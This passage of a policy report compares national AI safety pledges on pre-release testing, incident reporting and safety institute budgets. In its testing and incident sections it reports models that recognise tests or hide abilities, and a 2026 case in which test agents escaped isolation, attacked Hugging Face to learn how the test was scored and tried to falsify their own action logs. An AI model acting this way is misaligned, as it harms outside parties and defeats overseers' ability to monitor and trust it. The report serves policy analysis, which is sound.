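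The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests on cyberattacks. The institutes used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on methodological problems rather than comparing the models' scores. One lesson was that testers need to read what an agent did as well as check whether it succeeded, because an agent may fail for reasons that don't show it is harmless, such as a website not loading.

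A government that wanted its result to be comparable with another's would therefore have to use the same model, language, translation, prompts, hosting, tools and marking. Even then, the scores could differ by chance. If a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time and two institutes each ask it 100 different questions, their scores will often differ by several points and could differ by about 8. With 1,000 questions each, they could differ by about 2.6 points. A reviewer who knew only that one country reported 87% and another 93% could not tell whether the results conflicted.

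These exercises are still encouraging for comparability, since the institutes found specific causes they could correct. But the institutes mostly used models anyone can download and tasks they could share. Tests for biological weapons would be harder to align because institutes keep the questions secret, sometimes from one another.

### Why a count of tests is a poor unit

Promising a set number of tests would be simpler for governments. NIST already publishes such a count, reporting that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that had not yet been released. The count shows that CAISI is active, but an evaluation may cover one danger or five, and may take place before or after release.

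A government that had to test 50 models could meet the target by running an automated test on 50 minor versions of the same model. It would reach the target faster by avoiding the newest models, which take the most work. Developers could also change the count by releasing one large update or six small ones.

Coverage, the share of released models that are tested, is a better measure than the number of tests. If State C tests 30 of the 60 frontier models released on its market and State D tests all 3 on its own, C has done ten times as many tests but has left 30 models unexamined. Coverage still depends on what counts as a test, and it would not show whether D's three tests were any good.

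Adding up tests across countries can also count the same model twice. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024. If each counted one test, the total would be two tests of one model. This resembles the double counting that the Paris rulebook forbids for emissions cuts, except that a second test may be worth having. If two tests each miss a danger 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If the second institute repeats the first one's questions and methods, it will probably miss whatever the first one missed. Using the same test therefore makes countries easier to compare, but using different tests catches more dangers. Governments could get some of both benefits by sharing a core test and letting each institute add its own.

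### Models that recognise a test

Testers assume a model will behave the same way after release. That assumption is weaker if the model can recognize a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. If shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models are much more capable in general, so they may well do better.

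A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. One that does change its behaviour could refuse a harmful request in the laboratory but accept it from a customer, or deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills. The concern is practical because, according to 高, the UK's institute warned in August 2026 that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks.

National results are also harder to compare when a model can tell that it is being tested. If one country uses exam questions and another copies the records of a real company, the model may recognise only the first as a test and behave better on it, so the first country would report a safer model. Testers can check for this by making the same task more or less realistic and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also train the model briefly on the task, since a sudden jump in its score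 may mean that it was hiding an ability it already had. Both checks take time, and the second requires more than ordinary customer access, so a pledge that guarantees access only to the public interface would rule it out.

### Models that stay inside the company

A duty to test before release does not apply to a model its developer never releases. Axios reported in November 2026 that the leading companies have such models.

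A company can use an unreleased model to write its software, run experiments or help build the next model. During that use, the model could damage other people's systems, or thieves could steal its weights. Testing can also be dangerous. 高 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in mid-2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

Most of the arrangements in the table are tied to a model's release. China's rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The EU's duties mainly concern models that developers place on the market, although the Code asks signatories to assess those models during development too. The June order gives the US government access before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so it sets no date for access if the developer doesn't plan to share the model.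 CAISI has tested unreleased models, but only because their developers agreed.

Some rules and proposals also cover developers' internal use of their models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. The SAFE draft would require tests before internal deployment. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators in September for more examination of models before internal and external deployment, and for mandatory independent audits.

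Because a pledge to test models before release doesn't cover models kept for internal use, a state's testing record could look better even as the danger grew. If a state's developers released ten moderately capable models and kept two very powerful ones, the state could truthfully report that it had tested every released model. A tougher release test would also give developers another reason to keep their best models for internal use.

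Governments could close part of the gap by requiring a test before anyone uses a model for anything other than testing. They would need to define when such use begins, because developers often start using a model while still training it. An inspector can see a public release from anywhere, but would need the company's records to find out when its staff began using a model.

### A minimum comparable pledge

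A government could make its promise comparable by filling in ten fields:

*Before [moment], [tester] will test every [model covered] for [dangers], using [test and version], with at least [access], [working days] and [effort]. The developer may not proceed if [result]. Within [days], [body] will publish [items].*

Companies already hold much of the information that a government would need to check such a pledge. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that companies disclose before training which groups will evaluate a model, what resources those groups will have and how many weeks they will get. Outsiders could then check at release whether the company had done what it said. Where the details are commercially sensitive or would help attackers, Belfield would let companies give them only to trusted bodies such as their home government.

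Two officials who separately fill in the template for the June order could describe very different pledges. For working days, one might write 30 because the order mentions that number, while the other writes 0 because a developer can offer less or decline. For the blocking result, one might write "none", as the text suggests, while the other remembers GPT-5.6 and writes "no government approval".

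Officials should therefore enter in the template only what the pledge guarantees, so both would write 0 days and no blocking result. They should then fill in a second copy with what happened to the covered models over the past year. The second copy matters for voluntary arrangements, because the UK's first copy would be nearly blank even though its institute may test more thoroughly than some countries with binding laws.

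| Field | Would the two officials agree? |
|---|---|
| Moment | Yes for public release; only with a shared definition for internal use |
| Tester | Yes |
| Models covered | Yes, if the threshold is public and both count compute in the same way |
| Dangers | Yes, if they choose from a common list |
| Test and version | Yes, if the test has a name and date |
| Access | Yes, if they choose between interface, safeguards removed and weights |
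| Working days | Yes |
| Effort | Partly: they can count attempts and computing budget but not the testers' skill |
| Blocking result | Yes for a score; no for a phrase such as "unacceptable risk" |
| Publication | Yes |

Before adopting the template, governments could cheaply check whether officials interpret it the same way by asking officials from several countries to fill it in for the same three laws. The officials would probably agree on most fields, but they would struggle with effort and with results that depend on judgement, which strongly influence whether a test finds anything.

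With completed templates, a reviewer could rank two pledges whenever one was at least as demanding in every field and stricter in at least one. Many pairs would remain unranked. For example, twenty days of testing with the weights is not clearly more or less demanding than sixty days with the public interface. As with compute thresholds, the reviewer could not add the pledges up but could check them against an agreed minimum, which for testing would be set for each field. Whether those minimums were enough would depend on how well the tests predict harm, which nobody yet knows.

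### Tests that wear out

Critics of standardised tests argue that the tests would be out of date soon after governments agreed on them. Models improve quickly, and a test of dangerous skills no longer distinguishes between new models once they all pass it. Developers can also train models for a known test. Governments might take longer to negotiate an agreement on one test than the test would remain useful.

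Governments could answer the first problem by standardising the procedure and replacing the questions on a schedule. They could run each new version alongside the old one on the same models for a few months. If those models averaged 80% on the old test and 50% on the new one, reviewers would know that the drop came from harder questions. This would work less well once models scored nearly 100% on the old version, so governments would have to replace it before then. A test that every model passes also has some use, because governments then know that they can no longer rely on models lacking the skill and should test the safeguards instead.

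Developers usually train for a high score on a benchmark, but on a test of dangerous skills they want a low one. If they get it by removing the dangerous knowledge from the model, the test has done some good. However, the model may learn only to refuse or fail those particular questions. Testers could catch this by asking new questions on the same skill, or by training the model further to see whether the skill returns.

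Governments that keep their test questions secret need a way to trust one another's results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties when one country evaluates another's model: confirming that it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets and making the evaluation effective. They suggest running the test in a secure part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Neither side would see the other's sensitive data, and both could check that the tested model matched the one in use. They warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Even perfect hardware would not solve the third difficulty, because it could prove that a test took place as agreed but not that the test would have found the danger.

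## Incident reporting rules

Incident reports describe events that have already happened, so unlike tests before release, they don't have to predict what a model might do. Reporting rules seem the easiest safety pledges to compare, because each has a definition of an incident, a deadline and a recipient. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Both states define an incident in the same way, so New York's rule is stricter regardless of one's theory of AI risk.

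Few pairs of incident reporting deadlines are easy to compare, partly because the rules cover different incidents. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the largest models five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it is of little use here because the law does not cover most such breaches.

### What counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It does not cover near misses, in which nobody came to harm but easily could have.

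California's SB 53 is narrower. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly lists what the law calls critical safety incidents, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the wording:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
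- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, only the deception clause can apply before any harm has occurred. New York and Illinois have copied this definition. An earlier press release from the California State Senate gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents without mentioning injury, so anyone who compared laws by their official summaries would think SB 53 covered much more than it does.

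| Rule | Start date | Events covered | Near misses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper; December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | The four kinds of harm above | No | Only harm during real-world trials |
| EU Code of Practice, largest models | 2 August 2025 | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Some breaches | Unclear for models never released |
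| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Only dangerous deception | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | 1 November 2025 | Damage to networks or data above set levels | No | Yes, if it damages a network |
| South Korea, Network Act | August 2024 for the 24-hour deadline | Intrusions into the systems of online service companies | No | Yes, if it causes an intrusion |
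| Japan, AI Promotion Act | 1 September 2025 | None | No | No |

The deadlines and recipients differ as much as the definitions.

| Rule | Clock starts when | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider or the user organisation becomes aware | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Nothing automatically |
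| EU Code | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for others | AI Office | Nothing automatically |
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
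| New York | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report |
| China | The network's operator discovers the incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others | Cyberspace regulators, and for critical infrastructure the police | Nothing automatically |
| South Korea | The company learns of the intrusion | 24 hours | Science ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency | Nothing automatically |
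| Japan | No clock | None | None | Government findings, if it investigates |

The EU's 2026 amendments gave the AI Act two start dates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the reporting article has applied since August 2026. But the sections that define high-risk systems will apply only from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the reporting duty covers few systems, or perhaps none. A reviewer who recorded only the reporting article's date would therefore date the EU's working rule at least 16 months too early.

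None of the three East Asian countries sets a deadline specifically for reporting AI incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires incident monitoring but sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. Japan's act lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and companies are supposed to cooperate. China requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content they discover but sets no fixed deadline.

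China and South Korea have strict deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents in general. In China, the duty to report begins at levels of damage such as a leak of a million people's data or direct losses of 5 million yuan. Ranking countries by deadline alone would put China first, even though its rule would not require a report if a chatbot coached someone through making a poison. China and South Korea also require the report from whoever runs the damaged network, while the American and EU rules require it from the company that built the AI.

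### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the test was scored.

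The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and the company announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July.

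| Rule | Did it require a report? | Who would report | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No: the agents were not a high-risk system on the market, and the article did not yet apply | Nobody | None |
| EU Code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI | 25 July |
| California | No, according to a state official | OpenAI | 4 August, if the law had covered it |
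| New York | No: the act had not taken effect | OpenAI | 23 July, if the law had applied and covered it |
| China, if the servers had been there | Only if the damage was large enough | Hugging Face | Usually within 4 hours of discovery |
| South Korea, if the servers had been there | Yes | Hugging Face | Within 24 hours of learning of the intrusion |
| Japan | No | Nobody | None |

The EU entry is uncertain because OpenAI had signed the Code, but the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for the market. GPT-5.6 was also involved, and OpenAI sold another version of it. The AI Office does not routinely publish the reports it receives, so other governments cannot use them to see how it interprets the rule. Hugging Face may also have had duties under data protection law, which in the EU gives organisations 72 hours to report most leaks of personal data.

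A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. In July, Arnold and Llerena had thought the answer less clear. Nobody had been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. The exception for tests arguably did not protect OpenAI, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill and its designers had not planned for an attack on a real company. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone, and hard to argue that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

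Some of the missing evidence came on 26 August, when METR reported that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This strengthens the case for deception, though not necessarily for catastrophic risk. The report appeared 16 days after the official's statement and 22 days after California's deadline would have passed. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive and dangerous before the duty to report begins, even though reports are supposed to help governments find that out.

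Even a required report might have contained little. According to the text of SB 53 on the legal site Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly the company warned its victims. The EU Code requires more follow-up, with updates every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution, whereas California merely allows developers to amend their first report.

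The break-in has increased support for a wider rule. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order does not by itself change the legal definition of an incident.

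### Deadlines that start at discovery

OpenAI told the public about the break-in sooner than the EU Code, California or New York would have required, but it did not notice the intrusion until eight days after it began. It had also missed earlier signs. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, and that security alerts followed on 27 June and 5 July. Staff who investigated the June alert decided they did not need to stop the test. Under a broader law, a regulator would have to decide whether these were separate incidents with their own deadlines or early parts of one incident that OpenAI discovered only in July.

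A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can have a better compliance record than one that notices quickly. Suppose a rule gives companies 15 days from discovery to report any break-in by their models. One company notices an incident after 60 days and reports it 3 days later, so it complies. Another notices an incident the day it happens but takes 16 days to report it, so it breaks the rule, even though its report arrives 47 days sooner after the incident.

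The total delay has two parts:

time from event to report = time to detect + time to report after detection

Most deadlines limit only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. The four items California requires in a report do not include the date of discovery, so an official who had only those items could not work out how long the developer took to discover the incident, how long it then took to report it, or whether it met the 15-day limit. The AI Act goes slightly further, because its reporting period can start when the organisation using a system becomes aware of an incident, even if the provider has not yet heard. This gives providers a reason to make sure their customers tell them about problems quickly.

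Governments could require companies to report when each incident happened, when it was discovered and when it was reported. They could then compare detection times, but only for incidents that someone noticed. A company that never found its best-hidden incidents would have a misleadingly short average. To check for this, a regulator could arrange harmless imitation incidents without warning the monitoring team, and record how many the team found and how quickly. A pledge to detect 90% of such imitations within a day would be easier to compare than a pledge to report incidents within 15 days of discovery, provided that the imitations were equally hard to detect.

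### More reports can mean better safety

If reporting rules are hard to compare, reviewers might count the reports instead. The number of reports depends on at least three things:

reports = incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

Suppose companies in State E have 100 incidents, notice 20% of them and report half of those. They file 10 reports. Companies in State F have 30 incidents, notice 80% and report all of those, which makes 24 reports. State F has fewer than a third as many incidents but more than twice as many reports. If reviewers treated a low count as a good score, State E could improve its score further if its companies looked for incidents less carefully.

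Medicine shows how large the undercount can be. In a 2011 study in *Health Affairs*, David Classen and colleagues examined 795 patient records from three American hospitals with good reputations for safety work. Their combined methods found 393 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up 4. If those systems had caught a tenth of the cases, reports would have risen almost tenfold without any change in patient care.

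In a 2015 study in *PLOS ONE*, Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues found no significant link between English hospitals' incident reporting rates and deaths. Hospitals that reported more incidents had fewer negligence claims per bed. This fits the idea that reporting accompanies good safety habits, although a correlation cannot show that one causes the other. Staff reported more when hospitals kept reports confidential and told them what had happened as a result.

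A rise in reports can also mean that more incidents are happening. American air traffic controllers reported 1,234 cases of aircraft coming too close together in the 2009 financial year and 1,887 in the next, a rise of 53%. The Federal Aviation Administration attributed the rise to new programmes that let controllers report mistakes without punishment. In 2013 the transport department's inspector general tested this explanation by looking at centres that had used automatic detection for years. Their count had also risen, from 353 to 489, or 39%. Better reporting probably explained part of the national increase, but air travel also seemed to have become less safe.

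AI companies have no method of detecting incidents that has stayed the same for years, and they are still learning where to look. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after a review of more than 141,000 items. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants them to log such events systematically. If they do, the number of recorded incidents will rise even if models are not behaving worse.

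A reviewer can sometimes estimate how many incidents nobody found. Suppose a company's monitors find 40 incidents, outside auditors find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitors caught 12 of the auditors' 30 incidents, which suggests that they catch about 40% of all incidents. The true total would then be about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The two groups found 58 between them, so they missed about 42. This method, which ecologists also use to count fish, assumes that the two searches are independent. If some incidents are hard for both groups to find, the real total will be higher than 100.

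Counting also requires agreement on what one incident is. The public AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face break-in as one incident with 12 reports, most of them presumably news stories and company statements. Someone else could count it by company, as two incidents, or by agent, as 700. When several laws cover an event, a developer may have to report it to California, New York and the EU, and the victim may also file a report. Anyone adding up national totals would need a shared reference number for each event to avoid counting it several times.

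### Shared definitions and their risks

The OECD has done the most to give governments a common vocabulary. Its 2024 definitions separate an AI incident, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The four kinds of harm resemble those in the EU's AI Act, but harm does not have to be serious to count as an incident. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The items describe the event, the harm, the people affected, the AI system and the setting in which it was used.

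Two governments that filled in the same items could compare individual records, for example by checking how often the harm was physical or the system was acting without supervision. They could also record hazards, which most current laws leave out. But the framework has no reporting requirement, no deadline and no check that companies have looked for incidents, so the totals would still be hard to interpret.

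The OECD also runs a monitor that finds incidents in news stories. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels the break-in an incident because a malfunction led directly to a cyberattack that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. Still, the entry shows that definitions can differ enough for the same event to appear in an international list of incidents and fall below California's threshold.

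Some governments are trying to align the definitions. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template under the AI Act, and wants them to fit the OECD's work. Signatories of the Paris Call also favour a shared classification.

There is a reasonable case for waiting to set an international definition, which would be harder to revise than a state's because every participant would have to agree. Arnold and Llerena expect the right scope of reporting to change as people learn which events matter. Once an unexpected behaviour is familiar, regulators may learn little from another report of it. They therefore want regulators to be able to revise the details without a new law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes a similar problem in AI policy generally, where governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people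 exposed to serious risks.

New York's law shows that states can lose warning of future harm when they agree early on a shared definition. In September 2025, its bill covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The scenarios included a model acting without a user's request and a model escaping. The Hugging Face break-in might well have qualified. New York then adopted California's definition, which made the two laws easy to compare but removed much of the early warning its own bill could have provided.

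Governments could make incident reports partly comparable by agreeing on what a report must contain, while keeping their own rules about when a company must file one. A reviewer could then apply one government's definition of an incident to another's records. But this works only for events that both require companies to report. If the EU had 50 reports and 2 of them met California's definition, the reviewer could compare those 2 with California's total. The other 48 would have no counterpart, because California would not have required companies to report such events.

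A broad duty to file short reports would leave fewer gaps. Arnold and Llerena suggest that governments could require brief reports on many more kinds of event and keep narrow definitions for more burdensome duties. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and allow more time for events that are not urgent. Each government could then pick out the incidents that met its own definition, and return to the wider set if that definition proved wrong. Officials would have many more reports to read, so governments would need enough staff who could tell a harmless mistake from an early sign of something worse.

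## Safety institutes and their capacity

A government that requires tests or incident reports needs people who can run the tests and understand the reports. It could therefore pledge to maintain a capable safety institute that employs them. Governments promised something close to this in Seoul in 2024, but did not say how big or skilled an institute should be.

### What the institutes disclose

A reviewer would probably look first at an institute's money, staff and computers. In the table, "missing" means that an outsider cannot readily find a current official figure.

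| Body | Money | Staff | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m a year | More than 100 technical staff | Priority access to shared public computers worth over £1.5bn |
| US centre (CAISI) | $10m or $11m in 2026 | Missing | Missing |
| EU AI Office | Missing | More than 125 in 2025, technical and other | Missing |
| Japan | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Singapore | S$50m for its parent centre in 2022 | Missing | Missing |
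| Canada | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Missing | Missing |
| South Korea | Missing | About 30 planned in 2024 | Missing |
| India | About 200m rupees over five years for the programme it belongs to | Missing | Missing |
| China's association | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Two-thirds of the cells in the table have no data, and only the UK's row is complete. The UK figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. The institute reports its computing power as the value of machines it shares with other researchers, which doesn't show how many hours it gets on them.

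India and China are hard to fit into the table. India's institute spreads its projects among universities, so it has no single staff to count. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links several universities and laboratories that have their own budgets. The Cyberspace Administration handles regulation.

| Body | Access to unreleased models | Legal powers over developers | Evaluations |
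|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, by agreement | None | Publishes selected results, no official total |
| US centre (CAISI) | Yes, by agreement | None | More than 40 completed by May 2026, but it has stopped publishing |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access, though its reach before release is unclear | Can evaluate and restrict models and fine developers | Missing |
| Japan | Missing | None | Testing guides and joint exercises |
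| Singapore | Missing | None | Joint exercises |
| Canada | Missing | None | Joint exercises |
| South Korea | Missing | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Joint exercises |
| India | Missing | None | Missing |
| China's association | Missing | None | Reports by member organisations |

The EU has the strongest powers but discloses little about its resources. The UK, whose resources are the best documented, has no powers. Which of the two is more capable depends on whether developers cooperate. A British minister told Parliament that developers respect the UK institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The government could lose this access even if the budget stayed the same.

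In July 2025, Members of Parliament asked whether the institute should have statutory powers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), and that October they asked about binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament). Ministers replied both times that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

### Why the headline budget misleads

On 28 October 2026 the British Chancellor, John Healey, announced more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, as Koopman reported in *Budget 2026* (2026). The AI Security Institute will get £120 million of this. Another £359 million is for related defences, including a biosecurity programme, two cyber-defence projects and a £40 million unit to detect AI agents operating outside their intended controls. A reviewer could record the new British spending on AI safety as £120 million, £479 million or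 more than £700 million, depending on whether they count only the institute's share, add the related defences, or include the whole package.

The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits are valued at the companies' prices and probably cost the companies much less to provide.

Governments also announce totals for different periods. The UK's 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that this was part of a £2 billion AI plan running from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so it comes to about £60 million a year. Comparing the £240 million with the American centre's $10 million makes UK spending look 32 times as large, when the yearly figures differ by a factor of about eight. The new £120 million is harder to interpret because HM Treasury's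 *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for it.

The American centre's budget is uncertain. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the centre and "no less than" $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11 million, perhaps because that figure includes money from elsewhere in NIST.

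Staff numbers can mislead in the same way. An institute might list 40 people, 15 of whom are on loan from other agencies for half their time. It would have the equivalent of 32.5 full-time staff. If the other agencies still pay the 15, the institute's budget will understate what the government spends on it.

Institutes with equal budgets may also do different work. Gates and Szakal say the American centre would use an increase to $28 million partly to test commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse Chinese models, and promote the adoption of American AI abroad. The British institute studies how AI could manipulate people and how society could become more resilient, and it funds outside researchers. Each institute therefore spends some of its budget on work the other doesn't do.

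The British and American governments are moving their AI safety institutes closer to their leaders. A minister said in July 2026 that the British institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with CAISSI's findings, while others hope it will gain prominence and money. Such moves can also change an institute's budget without changing what it can do, for example if another department starts paying for its building and lawyers.

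### Two budgets on a common basis

A reviewer could compare the British and American budgets in five steps.

1. **Use one year.** If the UK spends its £240 million evenly, it will spend £60 million a year. The American $10 million is already a yearly figure.
2. **Line up the years.** The British financial year starts in April and the American one in October, so the UK's 2026–27 and the American 2026 overlap by only six months. This matters little unless a budget is changing quickly.
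3. **Convert the currency.** Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate £60 million is $80.5 million.
4. **Adjust for prices.** A pound buys roughly as much in Britain as $1.45 does in the United States, but computer chips cost about the same in both. If half the money goes on local costs such as rent and salaries, the British budget is worth (30 × 1.45) + (30 × 1.34), or about $84 million.
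5. **Match the functions.** The reviewer would remove work that only one institute does, and add similar work that other agencies do. Neither government publishes enough detail for this.

After four steps the British budget is about 8.4 times the American one, close to the Associated Press's estimate of eight. The fifth step could change the answer much more than the other adjustments, as could the choice of year. At the market exchange rate, each of these comparisons is arithmetically correct:

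| UK figure | US figure | UK budget ÷ US budget |
|---|---|---|
| £60m a year | $10m for the centre | 8 |
| £60m a year | $55m for all of NIST's AI work | 1.5 |
| £100m a year, if the extra £120m lasts three years | $28m requested for 2027 | 4.8 |
| £180m, if the UK spends the extra £120m in one year | $10m for the centre | 24 |

An American official who wanted to look generous could choose the second row, and a British official could choose the fourth. Disclosure rules like those in the Paris rulebook would make either choice obvious.

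Even a perfect conversion wouldn't show how much money is enough. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the American centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is ten times its current budget and somewhat more than the British one. In June 2026, a House committee advanced his bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). To assess his figure, Congress would need to know which tests the centre can't run now and what they would cost.

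### Ten small institutes and one large one

The institutes' combined budget may be a poor measure of what they can do together. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests can make a model's cyber skills look weaker than they are, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute that can afford only cheap tests may therefore get falsely reassuring results.

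Suppose that a demanding evaluation costs c, and institute i can spend bᵢ on such work. If ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number, then the number of evaluations is:

- Working separately: ⌊b₁/c⌋ + ⌊b₂/c⌋ + … + ⌊bₙ/c⌋
- Pooling their money: ⌊(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)/c⌋

Ten institutes with $500,000 each have $5 million between them. If an evaluation costs $2 million, none of them can afford one alone, but they can run two by pooling their money. A single institute with $5 million could also run two.

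Pooling is harder than the formula suggests. Testers of biological risks may need security clearances that other governments do not recognise. Developers may also refuse to give ten institutes access to an unreleased model, because each additional institute increases the risk of theft.

One strong institute can serve many states because its published findings are a public good. In a comparison on its website, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Any government can use this finding to estimate how soon a dangerous skill might appear in a downloadable model, without running its own tests.

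States that rely on another country's safety institute depend on it to keep working and publishing. The American centre hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned a few months later. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. A state that had relied on those reports would have lost them without any change in its own policy.

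Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that no single government has the capacity to manage AI alone, and that overlapping bodies provide backup if one fails. This is a good argument for having several institutes if they could take over one another's work. But ten institutes that can each run only cheap tests could not replace one that runs expensive tests.

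Small institutes can still do things that a large one cannot, because they know local languages and laws and can advise their own governments on whether a foreign finding applies at home. A few competent people may be enough for this, so a small country could reasonably pledge to understand and use other institutes' results instead of reproducing them.

### How the network divides the work

The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The AI Security Institute (2026) does not list India or China. The network therefore includes the US, which has the most frontier developers, but not China, which has the second most.

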